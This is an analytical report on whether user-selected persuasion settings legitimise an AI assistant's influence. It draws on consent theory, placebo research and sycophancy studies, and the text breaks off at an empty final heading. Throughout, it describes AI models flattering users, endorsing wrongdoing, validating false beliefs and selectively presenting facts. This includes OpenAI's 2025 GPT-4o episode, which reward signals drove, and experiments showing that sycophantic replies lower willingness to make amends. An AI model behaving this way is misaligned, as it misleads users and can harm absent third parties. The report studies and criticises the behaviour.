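# Can user-selected persuasion settings make an AI's influence legitimate?

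## What persuasion settings are and what they are asked to justify

A persuasion setting lets the user of an AI assistant choose how the assistant tries to influence them, including how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees and how hard it presses a point. AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are conversational programs that run on large language models. People consult them about quarrels, health worries and half-made plans as well as office work, so the manner of an answer can affect what a person believes or does. Companies used to set that manner for everyone, but since 2025 OpenAI in particular has let users choose part of it from ready-made menus. A company can then defend the assistant's influence by saying that the user asked for it. How good that defence is depends on what the controls do and on what a person's permission can make acceptable.

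### From a withdrawn update to a settings menu

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the withdrawn version as "overly flattering or agreeable". *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reported that one user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet and received enthusiastic encouragement. The writer Tim Urban pasted in some chapters of a manuscript and reported feeling "like Mark Twain".

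A longer post-mortem, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained how this happened. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers had said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and later called that the wrong decision.

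The trial result matters for any setting that relies on what users pick. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that a flattering answer probably wins when people compare two answers side by side, but that people come to hate the flattery once it is everywhere. If she is right, what someone picks in the moment is weak evidence of what they will want after a month.

As a remedy, OpenAI said it would train its models away from flattery and promised users more control, including a choice among several default personalities. It argued that a single default could not suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. The promise of more control moved some of the responsibility for the assistant's manner from the company to the user, though it was hardly an offer to bring the flattery back.

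The first presets, released later in 2025, were named Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. On 12 November 2025 OpenAI released a new model with a revised list, which its *GPT‑5.1* (2025) called base styles and tones. Listener became Friendly, Robot became Efficient, and the company added Professional, Candid and Quirky. The same release made the most-used version of the model "warmer by default", so people who never opened the menu also got a warmer assistant. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reported the changes and noted that users are strongly attached to ChatGPT's personality and openly revolt when it changes.

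On 19 December 2025, OpenAI added finer controls that let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) traced these controls to an outcry that GPT-5 sounded less friendly than its predecessor, GPT-4o. Within eight months, OpenAI had heard complaints that its assistant was too warm and then that it was too cold, and adjustable settings are an obvious response to such conflicting demands. When OpenAI moved to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users began building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

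### What users can choose in late 2026

ChatGPT now has seven personalities: Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. OpenAI's help page describes Default as "clear and neutral" and presents all seven as styles, since changing the personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows. A separate warmth control can be set to More, Default or Less, and it stays at Default unless the user changes it.

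The sample answers in OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* suggest that a control over style can be a persuasion setting. When asked for job interview tips, the assistant with warmth set to More begins "You've got this" and then recommends a few strong stories and practice out loud. With warmth set to Less, it gives similar advice without the encouragement. "You've got this" is a mild prediction that the person will do well, and the model has no evidence for it. This hardly matters in a list of interview tips, but it would matter more if the person had asked whether to resign.

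The lower setting does not remove the effect entirely, either. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new personality settings let you pick the vibe*, a tester chose the Professional style, turned down warmth and enthusiasm, and remarked that Christmas was a few days off. ChatGPT still offered comfort, replying that anyone who felt unprepared was in very good company.

"More" and "Less" are also relative to a baseline that OpenAI controls and has changed, for example in November 2025. Users also disagree about where the baseline is now. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, from September 2026, found Reddit users divided over whether the assistant had become less sycophantic.

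Anthropic, by contrast, is removing its style menu. Claude used to have preset styles, with one called Normal as the default. The alternatives listed in Anthropic's *Configure and use styles* concerned length and formality, with no option for agreement. Anthropic's *Styles are moving to skills* says that most of the presets will disappear along with the menu. Users can instead turn on "skills", which include any styles they wrote themselves, or describe the tone they want in general instructions, which apply to every conversation according to Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's Personalization Features*. A user who wants a warmer Claude therefore has to ask for that tone in writing.

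A user who writes no instructions gets the character that Anthropic trains Claude towards, though Anthropic concedes in *Claude’s Constitution* that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it. The values expressed by default also vary with the model and the language. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) found this variation by using 300,000 conversations to place Claude's answers on a few scales, including one from emotional warmth to rigour.

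Gemini also relies mostly on the user's own words. In Google's office applications, users can write standing instructions about style and tone. Google extended this feature in September from Docs to Gmail, Sheets and several other places (*Custom instructions for Gemini in Workspace now available in more apps*, 2026). On its help page, Google suggests asking for a "professional but enthusiastic tone". The feature is on by default, but the user supplies the instructions. Gemini may also get something closer to ChatGPT's menu. *Gemini could finally let you choose how friendly it sounds* (Pal, 2026) reports that Google was testing controls for the energy, warmth, formality and speed of Gemini's voice in July.

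Users of companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which offer ongoing conversation with an artificial character, make this choice even earlier, by picking or designing the character before they start talking to it.

### Five terms

Persuasion is an attempt to change what someone believes, wants or does by communicating with them. The plainest form is giving reasons. Tone, timing, praise and repetition also persuade, often alongside good reasons.

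Manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's judgement instead of giving them reasons. A salesman manipulates a customer when he invents a deadline to keep the customer from comparing prices. Philosophers disagree about exactly what counts as manipulation, and all of them find warmth hard to classify, because kindness can help a frightened person think but can also make a weak argument feel strong.

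Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, whether or not they asked for it. It covers more than compliments, and OpenAI counted validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the faults of the April update. A flattering mode is a persuasion setting that produces the same conduct on request, so that the AI praises, agrees with or sides with the user more than the facts warrant. Its answers might match sycophantic ones word for word, and the only difference would be that somebody had asked for them.

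Consent is permission, and it can turn an act that would wrong a person into one that does not. A surgeon's incision, for example, would be an assault without it. Only valid consent does this, and to give it a person must at least be competent, understand what they are permitting, and not be under someone else's control.

Influence is legitimate when it does not wrong the person who receives it. Valid consent can make influence legitimate, but plenty of influence needs no consent. For example, a stranger may tell a driver that the bridge ahead is closed. Legitimacy also differs from benefit, since honest advice can turn out badly and a lie that nobody had any right to tell can keep someone content for years. It differs from legality too, since a statute can forbid a practice that the customer agreed to.

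### Building the menu, picking from it, and influencing the user

The phrase "the user chose it" combines three separate acts by different parties at different times. The provider decides which settings to offer, the user picks from them, and the AI then influences the user, perhaps for months.

Whoever builds the menu decides which options exist, what to call them and which one applies to people who don't choose. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, defends a short list by saying that many people prefer "simple, guided control" to a mass of settings (Simo, in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*). That is plausible, but it also means that most users choose among kinds of influence the company has already designed. With Claude's written instructions, users do some of the designing themselves, but they have to know what to ask for.

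Training a model for one setting can also change the answers given to people who never chose it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company trained its models for the Nerdy personality with a reward that turned out to favour metaphors about goblins and similar creatures. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of all mentions of "goblin". Yet during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions, and OpenAI concluded that it had spread to them from the Nerdy answers. The company retired the personality in March 2026. The metaphors were harmless, and the episode is not evidence that flattery has spread in this way. But the mechanism isn't specific to goblins, and rewarding a model for siding with users who asked it to could in principle change the answers that everyone else gets.

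Choosing a setting takes only a few taps by comparison, and it changes ChatGPT's manner in every conversation, including those already under way. The influence can also come before the choice. OpenAI said in November 2025 that ChatGPT could offer to update a user's preferences when it detected requests for a certain tone. In that case, the assistant has had a part in the choice that is supposed to authorise its conduct.

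The influence comes after the user chooses a setting and lasts longer than the act of choosing. It consists of answers the user cannot preview, on subjects they may not have considered when they made the choice. The model may also change. ChatGPT's personality settings apply across all models, so someone who chose Friendly last year may now be talking to a different model under the same label.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model began flattering people. Users had not chosen or consented to the flattery, and OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A persuasion setting adds a step between the company's decision and the model's behavior, in which the user chooses how the model may influence them.

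### Four example settings

Four settings, which differ in whose purpose the influence serves, make the problem concrete.

| Setting | Who sets the goal | Who gains |
|---|---|---|
| (a) "More warmth" | The user chooses the manner; the provider decides what counts as warm | The user, from pleasanter conversation; the provider, if the user comes back more often |
| (b) "Always take my side" | The user | The user, at least for the moment; the provider, again through repeat use |
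| (c) "Push me to keep to my running plan" | The user, in advance | Mainly the user, if the plan is a sensible one |
| (d) "Recommend partner products persuasively, in return for a cheaper subscription" | The provider and its commercial partners | The partners and the provider, from sales; the user, from the lower price |

ChatGPT already has a setting with nearly the same wording as "more warmth". Its menu doesn't include "always take my side" or the running coach, but a user can request either in an assistant's free-text instructions. How far the assistant complies depends on the provider's rules about flattery. The partner-products setting is hypothetical, modeled on the cheaper, ad-supported subscriptions that streaming services sell.

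The "more warmth" setting has no particular belief or action as its target, which makes it look innocent but also makes it hard to say exactly what the user has permitted. The running coach has a definite aim, and it will often work against what the user wants in the moment, such as staying in bed on a wet morning, to serve what they wanted when they made the plan.

"Always take my side" does nearly the opposite, since it gives people what they want now and may deprive them of something they would want on reflection. In Simo's example, someone with the power to edit a husband's traits might be tempted to make him always agree, but it is fairly clear why that would be a bad idea. The setting may also harm people outside the conversation who did not choose it, such as a sister the user has quarreled with and is asking about.

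The user need not care about the goal of promoting the partner products. They accept the sales talk in exchange for using the service, as a television viewer puts up with commercials. Unlike a commercial, the AI can respond to the user, and it may have information from earlier conversations about what worries them.

Users could also face the influence each setting produces without having chosen it. A provider could turn up the warmth for everyone without notice, or release a model that sides with every user, as OpenAI did by accident. An assistant could nag a person who had never mentioned running, or include paid recommendations in its advice without saying so. Many people would object to some or all of this. If users had chosen the setting, the provider could reply that they had asked for it. The question is whether choosing (a), (b), (c) or (d) makes an otherwise objectionable influence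 acceptable.

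## What consent must contain to make influence acceptable

The most developed theory of consent comes from medicine, where a patient's permission has to justify surgery, drugs and experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* (2011) describes how doctors moved during the twentieth century from assuming they knew best to putting patients in charge of their own care, and how abuses in research, including the Nazi experiments, pushed scientists the same way. Medical ethicists had to work out what makes consent valid. The same problem arises, in a very different setting, when someone tells an assistant always to take their side.

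### Authorising an influence and merely agreeing to it

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, distinguish two senses of informed consent. The first is autonomous authorisation, in which a person intentionally authorises a professional to do something, with substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others. The second is consent that satisfies an institution's rules, such as a signature on the right form after the right waiting period.

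Autonomous authorisation and legally valid consent can each occur without the other. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a nineteen-year-old who gives a kidney to her injured twin after years of thought and detailed talks with the transplant team. She authorises the operation autonomously, but her consent has no legal effect because her state sets the age for consenting to surgery at twenty-one. Conversely, under a North Carolina statute they cite, a signed form counted as valid consent if a reasonable person would have understood the information, even if the patient had not. A provider's records may show that a user selected the Friendly setting. That could satisfy a rule, but it is weak evidence that the user authorised flattery.

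Authorising something is also more than going along with it. A patient may submit to a doctor's orders as a child submits to a spanking from the school principal, yielding without giving permission. According to Faden and Beauchamp, a person who authorises an act takes on some responsibility for it and gives someone else the authority to carry it out, and must understand that they are doing both. Some people probably pick their assistant's personality the way they pick a ringtone. They choose freely and on purpose, but may never think of the choice as giving anyone permission.

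Consent requires substantial but not complete understanding, which a person can have without being told anything. A doctor who is about to have a familiar operation can consent to it without a briefing. Similarly, a researcher who studies sycophancy could consent to a flattering mode without opening the help page, while a user who scrolled past a long warning might not have consented.

Some philosophers would relax this condition further. In the Oxford talk *Waiver or Understanding*, Sreenivasan argues that a patient can validly consent without understanding the standard disclosure, since people can waive being informed. That seems right for a patient who would rather not hear how the surgeon will make the incision, but that patient still knows they are having an operation. A user who doesn't know that a friendlier manner might change the substance of the advice hasn't waived being told about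 that possibility.

Faden and Beauchamp treat competence as the ability to perform a particular task, which can come and go. They give the example of a patient who cannot consent to treatment during an acute manic phase but can at other times. Hospital staff use competence to decide whom to ask for consent. A settings menu has no such screening, so a person in a manic phase can choose an enthusiastic assistant as easily as anyone else.

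Faden and Beauchamp confine the term "informed consent" to medicine and research, because the term developed there. They accept that it could be stretched to cover any substantially autonomous authorisation, such as hiring an agent or having an appliance repaired, and a persuasion setting needs only this wider sense. They also argue that one consent procedure is better than another if, other things being equal, it produces more real authorisations, turns away fewer people who have given one, and lets through fewer who have not. They see no rational basis for calling a procedure acceptable only if some fixed share of people, such as 70% or 80%, truly authorise what follows. Someone comparing two designs for a settings screen could therefore use their test without choosing a threshold.

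### Which norm the user would waive

In *How to rethink informed consent*, Manson and O'Neill (2007) argue that treating information as a substance that flows from one container to another hides the act of communicating. They propose that consent works as a waiver. When a norm forbids an act, such as cutting people open, the person it protects can set the norm aside for a particular purpose and to a limited extent. The norm still holds outside those limits.

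On this view, anyone who defends a flattering mode by citing the user's consent has to name the norm that the user waived. Suppose a user pastes in the first chapter of a novel, and the assistant replies that it is ready to send to literary agents when it isn't. The most obvious norm at stake is the one against telling people false things. People waive that norm fairly often, for instance when they ask a friend for a kind word before a speech. But this user has also asked for advice, and an adviser is supposed to give an honest opinion. The user can waive that norm too, but doing so is riskier because they may then send the chapter to forty agents.

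There is also a norm against exploiting someone's weaknesses, here perhaps vanity or a fear of rejection, to bypass their judgement. It is less clear what waiving this norm would involve. The user would be giving up some of the judgement they need to monitor the arrangement, and this problem grows with time.

Labels such as "Friendly" and "More warmth" don't refer to any of these norms. A label such as "may praise your work more than it deserves" at least refers to the first, so a provider could more fairly claim that anyone who picked it had waived something. The running coach is easier to describe because it mostly involves the norm against pestering, which people waive whenever they ask a friend to get them out of bed. Users of the partner-products setting would have to waive a more important norm, the expectation that an adviser does not take money from the sellers whose goods it recommends.

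### Asking for deception

People ask for influence and pay for it. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point to widespread demand for persuasion in educational coaching, weight management and skill development. A client who hires a running coach wants to be pushed. The coach does not wrong the client by shouting for one more lap, although the same shout from a stranger would be rude.

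Deception is harder to ask for, because knowing about it tends to spoil it. Researchers face this problem when they study placebos, inert treatments that patients may respond to because they expect to improve. In one experimental design, they tell some participants that they are getting a drug but give them a placebo, and tell others that they are getting a placebo but give them the drug. Miller, Wendler and Swartzman (2005), in *Deception in Research on the Placebo Effect*, accept that nobody can give fully informed consent to this. They propose "authorized deception" instead, in which the consent form states that the investigators have intentionally misdescribed parts of the study, that an independent ethics committee has confirmed that the form describes the major risks and benefits accurately, and that the investigator will explain the truth at the end.

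Miller and colleagues describe two early tests in which warning participants about possible deception did not ruin the experiment. In the first, Holmes and Bennett told psychology students to expect between two and eight painful electric shocks, then gave them none. Some had heard beforehand that psychologists occasionally use deception, but their reported anxiety, pulse and breathing did not differ from those of the others. In the second, Wiener and Erker had 68 students read transcripts from a rape trial and misinformed some of them about the verdict. Half the students had read a form warning that they might be "purposefully misinformed", but the warning did not affect how they assigned responsibility. Psychology students may expect deception anyway, as Miller and colleagues concede, so the result might not hold for patients.

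If that result does hold more widely, a flattering mode may still work when it is honestly labelled, so a provider has little excuse for a vague label. But reading the label may give users no extra protection. Experiments on flattering AI give more direct evidence on this than studies of sham shocks.

Um (2024) argues in *Honesty in Human Subject Research* that, under the standard form, people still consent to too much at once. Someone who agrees to deception about "certain aspects" of a study, without knowing which ones, has given what Um calls global consent. One remedy is to specify the domain of the deception. Poker players agree that others may mislead them about the cards they hold, but not that others may hide an extra card up a sleeve. The other remedy is to list the alternatives without revealing which applies, as when researchers tell everyone in a drug trial that their pill may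 be medication or sugar.

Both remedies would suit an assistant. A user could permit exaggerated praise of their poems and nothing else. Or the provider could tell users that a compliment in this mode may be an honest assessment or mere encouragement, and ask whether they want compliments on those terms.

The rest of the research safeguards are harder to reproduce. Ethics committees have no stake in the study, whereas the company that sells an assistant also decides which settings to offer. Nobody debriefs users afterwards about which compliments they had earned. Psychologists' professional guidelines, which Miller and colleagues quote, allow deception only where no effective honest alternative is feasible, and a flattering mode may well fail that condition. *‘Placebo’ is a misnomer in clinical care* describes an honest alternative for doctors, who can offer reassurance, comfort and hope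 by taking time with patients and listening to them. An assistant that is patient and attentive and says nothing false may likewise give people much of what they want from flattery.

A defender of the setting can reply that flattery doesn't need such heavy safeguards. Miller and colleagues point out that researchers deceive participants for the benefit of science, while people who tell white lies usually mean to benefit the listener. This contrast supports the case for a flattering mode, provided the user is the one who gains.

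Consent does not help with the problem of one party holding two roles. In one of the deceptive experiments that Miller and colleagues examine, researchers caused pain in 13 women with irritable bowel syndrome and gave them placebos described as effective drugs. The gastroenterologist who ran the study was also the women's regular doctor. Miller and colleagues think that a clinician in both roles can hardly avoid violating medical ethics, even with every safeguard in place, and they suggest that somebody else do the research. A general-purpose assistant is in the same position as the gastroenterologist. If a flattering mode is on in every conversation, the program that overpraises a user's poem also answers a medical question about a lump. A provider could defend the mode more easily if it worked only in a separate character or a single project.

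### Placebos that patients know about

Placebo researchers have also tried telling patients the truth. In *Placebos without Deception*, Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues (2010) recruited 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome and gave 37 of them capsules in a bottle marked "placebo pills". The other 43 got no pills but the same attention from staff. Before patients learned their group, a doctor or nurse told all of them that the pills contained no medication, but also that the placebo effect is powerful, that the body can respond automatically, like Pavlov's dogs to the bell, and that taking the pills faithfully was critical. After three weeks, 59% of the patients on placebos reported adequate relief, against 35% of the others.

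These patients seem to have understood what they were taking. Of the 29 who answered a question about the pills' contents, 22 wrote sugar, flour, calcium or nothing, and only one suspected a test medication. They come close to meeting Faden and Beauchamp's conditions, and the pills still apparently helped them.

Later trials still find an effect, but a smaller one. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) pooled 60 trials with 4,648 participants and found a small average benefit of 0.35 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.39 when participants rated their own condition, but only 0.09 on objective measures, such as physiological readings or behaviour, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Open placebos given with an encouraging explanation had an effect of 0.38, against 0.11 without one, although this difference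 was not statistically significant. Fendel and colleagues rated only two of the trials as having a low risk of bias. Participants who know what they are taking and then rate their own symptoms can easily report what they think they ought to feel.

Two trials from 2024 differ in how well they fit this pattern. In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, patients given an open placebo reported pain 0.61 points lower on an 11-point scale just after treatment than patients given usual care, but the effect was not significant over the full year of follow-up. Schaefer, Kühnel and Enge (2024), in *Open-label placebos reduce weight in obesity*, report an effect on body weight, which can be measured objectively. Their trial had only 57 patients, so it complicates the pooled result rather than overturning it.

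Still, people can apparently benefit from an influence they expect, at least in how they feel. A user who turned up the "more warmth" setting may feel braver when the AI says "You've got this," even though they know the encouragement comes from that setting.

The comparison with a placebo is weaker for a flattering mode, because flattery makes claims and a sugar pill doesn't. A user told "your business plan is strong" may remortgage their house because of it. Feeling better is also most of what treatment for irritable bowel syndrome is meant to achieve, whereas a user can feel much better about a business plan that hasn't improved.

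### Whether an announced influence can still be hidden

The main argument against relying on consent starts from the idea that manipulation is hidden. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019, quoted in El-Sayed et al.) define it as "intentionally and covertly influencing" someone's decisions by exploiting their vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. Jones and Bergen (2024) explain in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* why this is supposed to be worse than argument. People persuaded by reasons understand how they changed their minds and can stand by the new belief, while people who discover they were manipulated feel "played" and cannot make sense of their own motives.

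By that definition, even a well-labelled flattering mode may manipulate the user who chose it, because they know that the assistant will flatter them but may not know when it is doing so. If it calls chapter three the best thing they have written, they can't tell whether this is its assessment or the flattery they asked for.

The natural reply is that people often consent to policies. Faden and Beauchamp accept that a patient could autonomously authorise a doctor to make every decision about treatment, and poker players agree to bluffing in general without knowing which bets are bluffs. Someone who knows the policy can also adjust for it. If the AI praises freely in this mode, for example, the user can give all of its praise less weight.

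Users can discount inflated praise only if they know how inflated it is. If every compliment overstated the work's merit by the same known amount, the user could subtract that amount without being misled. If the assistant praised everything equally highly regardless of merit, its praise would contain no information, and a user who understood this would ignore it. More likely, better chapters would get somewhat more praise and all of them would get too much. The user would then have reason to take the praise partly seriously, and any inflation they failed to subtract would mislead them. Poker players are on guard because they know the others want to win, but people do not usually listen to an adviser that warily.

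The defender could draw one more argument from the placebo trials. Praise might still be pleasant when the user gives it no weight as evidence, just as a sugar pill may soothe someone who knows it is sugar. If so, the praise doesn't change the user's beliefs and needs little permission. Whether people can enjoy praise without believing it is an empirical question that a definition of manipulation can't settle.

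Philosophers also disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Michael Klenk, as El-Sayed and colleagues note, argues that some manipulation is not. Some evidence about public opinion points the same way. *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025) lists 42 techniques that people use on each other in conversation and reports ratings of them from 164 people in the UK. Participants rated the manipulative and coercive techniques as overt and harmful, although the researchers had predicted that they would see them as covert. They rated the persuasive techniques as covert and fairly harmless. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a friend who says you would be letting everyone down by staying home is applying pressure fairly openly, while friendliness and humour can influence people without their noticing. Public opinion can't settle what manipulation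 is, but these ratings suggest that disclosure would leave much of what people object to in place.

Other definitions of manipulation identify a fault besides concealment. Robert Noggle includes both trickery and pressure that stops short of coercion, and says both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Klenk says the fault is carelessness. Cass Sunstein and T. M. Wilkinson, who both developed their accounts in debates about government nudges, focus on how the influence affects a person's deliberation. None of them was writing about a flattering mode, so the right-hand column below is this report's application of their definitions to one.

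| Account | What makes influence manipulative | What follows if a user understood and chose flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum | It is covert and exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making | The policy is no longer covert, though single compliments may be |
| Noggle | It tricks or pressures someone into a mistake | A compliment that aims to leave the user with a false belief is still manipulative |
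| Klenk | The influencer does not care whether the influence shows the person good reasons | The mode is still manipulative, because it praises whether or not there are reasons to |
| Sunstein | It does not sufficiently engage the person's capacity for reflection | Choosing the mode may involve reflection, but the compliments mostly bypass it |
| Wilkinson | It works by methods that pervert the person's choice | The mode is manipulative if the praise distorts what the user later decides |

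Disclosure is unlikely to stop influence from being manipulation except under the first of these definitions. Under the others, consent would have to make the influence acceptable even though it is still manipulation, just as a boxer's punch is still a punch when the opponent has agreed to the fight. This is possible in principle. El-Sayed and colleagues, following Noggle, treat manipulation as a pro tanto wrong, which always counts against an act but can be outweighed by other considerations. If manipulation is wrong because it fails to respect someone's autonomy, hardly any consideration could be more relevant than that person's autonomous request for it.

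"Always take my side" is a hard case under any of these accounts, because an assistant can side with a user without saying anything false, by choosing which true facts to mention. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no bright line between rational persuasion and manipulation. A user who has agreed to some exaggeration has not obviously agreed to the selective use of facts, which is much harder to notice.

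### Where the permission runs out

Even a real authorisation has limits. People can authorise others broadly, within general guidelines, or narrowly, for one carefully described procedure. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who argues from the proven benefits of exercise and also shames clients about their bodies. A client who asked the coach to push them has agreed to the arguments but not, without some further understanding, to the shaming. AI assistants make these limits harder to see because they adjust to each reply and may shift a person's views over a long period in steps too small to notice.

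Some influence clearly goes beyond what the user agreed to. Suppose a man has told his assistant to agree with him and then writes that the pain in his chest is only indigestion. If the assistant agrees, the provider cannot defend this by pointing to the setting, because a request for agreeable company cannot sensibly be read as a request for help in ignoring a heart attack.

Providers can fairly answer that open-ended permissions are normal and that users can switch a setting off once it goes further than they like. That answer works well for the running coach, whose nagging is hard to miss, but poorly for flattery, because people who enjoy it may see no reason to switch it off.

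The provider also has its own interests. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) describes Xiaoice, a companion chatbot created by Microsoft. Its designers explicitly optimised it for the number of turns in each conversation, and an in-house study found an average of 23, against nine for text conversations between people. A company with such a target has a reason to offer more warmth whether or not that is good for the user, and to interpret the user's permission broadly.

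A conflict of interest does not by itself invalidate consent. Surgeons earn money by operating, and personal trainers can earn more from clients who take longer to get fit. The usual remedy is to disclose the interest and let the client judge. A provider could do the same by stating next to the option that people who choose it tend to use the product more, if its data show that. Independent committees review research because disclosure is not always enough, and outside review of a persuasion setting would protect users more than further disclosure would.

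Burtell and Woodside also imagine a user who asks a virtual romantic partner what to get for dinner and hears the name of a restaurant that has paid for the mention. The partner-products setting would offer users that arrangement with a discount. Um argues that researchers cannot undo the wrong of deceiving someone by paying them afterwards, and that trying to may add an insult. A discount agreed in advance is different because the user can refuse it, but the label "partner products" may not tell them enough about what they are accepting. Someone who expects an occasional advertisement for running shoes has not agreed to a sales pitch that draws on what they said last week about their marriage.

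Users can waive norms that protect themselves, but not norms that protect other people. Suppose a user has quarrelled with their sister, and the assistant encourages them to believe that she is after their mother's money. If the user then stops speaking to her, she loses her relationship with a sibling partly because of a setting she had no say in.

The best reply is that friends take sides too, and an absent person has no right to a fair hearing in every private conversation. Faden and Beauchamp add that a person who authorises an act assumes some of the responsibility for it, which is a reason to hold the user answerable. Both points are sound, and they mean that one-sided sympathy need not wrong the sister. But the provider remains responsible too. A friend who made up grounds for suspicion would have wronged her even if the listener had asked for support, and so would a provider that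 built an assistant to do the same.

### When consent does not settle the matter

Some influence needs no consent, such as the stranger's warning about the closed bridge. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a long-standing view in bioethics that rational persuasion is always permissible because it appeals to a person's capacity to reason. An assistant can point out a flaw in a user's business plan without a setting that permits it, even if the user would rather not know. Ordinary courtesy probably needs no consent either, so mild warmth by default may need none. Um allows that even deception can be justified without consent, for instance to save an innocent person's life.

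Providers can't rely much on what most people would have agreed to. Um imagines a researcher who tells an upset participant that no reasonable person would mind such a trivial deception. The participant was entitled to refuse for a bad reason or no reason, and the researcher never gave them the chance. A company that increased flattery for everyone because its testers liked it would make the same mistake.

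Influence can also be wrong even when the person validly consented to it. El-Sayed and colleagues define exploitation as unjustly taking advantage of someone's circumstances, and it need not leave the victim worse off. Suppose a widower who has nobody to talk to subscribes to an AI companion that agrees with everything he says. He is competent, he knows what it does and why the company sells it, and nobody is pressuring him. If the company then triples the price because it knows he has nowhere else to go, it wrongs him, and his consent to the flattery does not excuse this.

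## Whether users understand what the setting does

Someone who sets ChatGPT's warmth control to More can expect its answers to sound warmer. If nothing else changes, that may be all they need to know. But suppose the setting also makes the assistant more likely to agree with a mistaken belief about a medicine, or to tell the user they were right in a quarrel. The user has then turned on an influence without knowing about it, and lacks the understanding that Faden and Beauchamp require for consent.

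Users can also misjudge how easily they are influenced. They may know that a mode flatters, choose it because they expect to see through the flattery, and be swayed anyway. Being swayed doesn't prove that the choice was uninformed, since people knowingly accept effects they can't resist, such as those of an anaesthetic. But a false belief about one's own resistance can make the choice uninformed, because without that belief the user might have refused the setting.

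### What agreement does to people's judgement

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how often AI models side with their users and how this affects people. They gave three collections of prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other developers, and counted how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do, excluding replies that didn't take a side.

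The first collection held 3,027 requests for general advice, on which people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The second held 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human endorsement rate was zero. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The third held 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto documents, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

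The headline figure, that models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread. The Reddit comparison must be in percentage points, because the human rate there was zero and nothing can be 51% more than zero. The 48% gap on general advice requests appears to be in percentage points too. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in those requests, more than twice the human rate.

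Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted on Reddit, where users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI over eight turns. The sycophantic version of the AI endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems did. Afterwards, all participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair things.

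| Effect of the sycophantic reply | Imagined dilemma, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dilemma, stated author varied (801 people) | Live chat about a real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 points (62%) | +1.53 points (43%) | +1.04 points (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 points (28%) | −1.03 points (21%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The percentages are relative to the average rating in the group the AI disapproved of. The live chat, which most resembles ordinary use, produced the smallest effects, about one point on the seven-point scale for being right and half a point for making amends. Those effects are still substantial for one short conversation about a real event. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, and 75% of those the AI had disapproved of apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of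 those it had endorsed.

People rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the AI 6 to 9% more, and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with a similar question. Many described the sycophantic AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", mistaking its sycophancy for an impartial opinion that happened to be in their favour. When people saw the adviser as more objective, its agreement affected them more.

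Part of the explanation may be that sycophantic answers were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective, an omission users can easily miss.

These experiments have limits as evidence about a setting. They compared endorsement with disapproval and had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take "neutral" replies as mild endorsement. Some of the gap may therefore come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves, and a user who switches from Default to More would not experience that part of the effect. Each participant had only one exchange, so the experiments don't show the effects over weeks. Participants also hadn't asked for agreement, whereas someone who selects "always take my side" at least knows from the start that the AI has a side.

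### The default is not a neutral baseline

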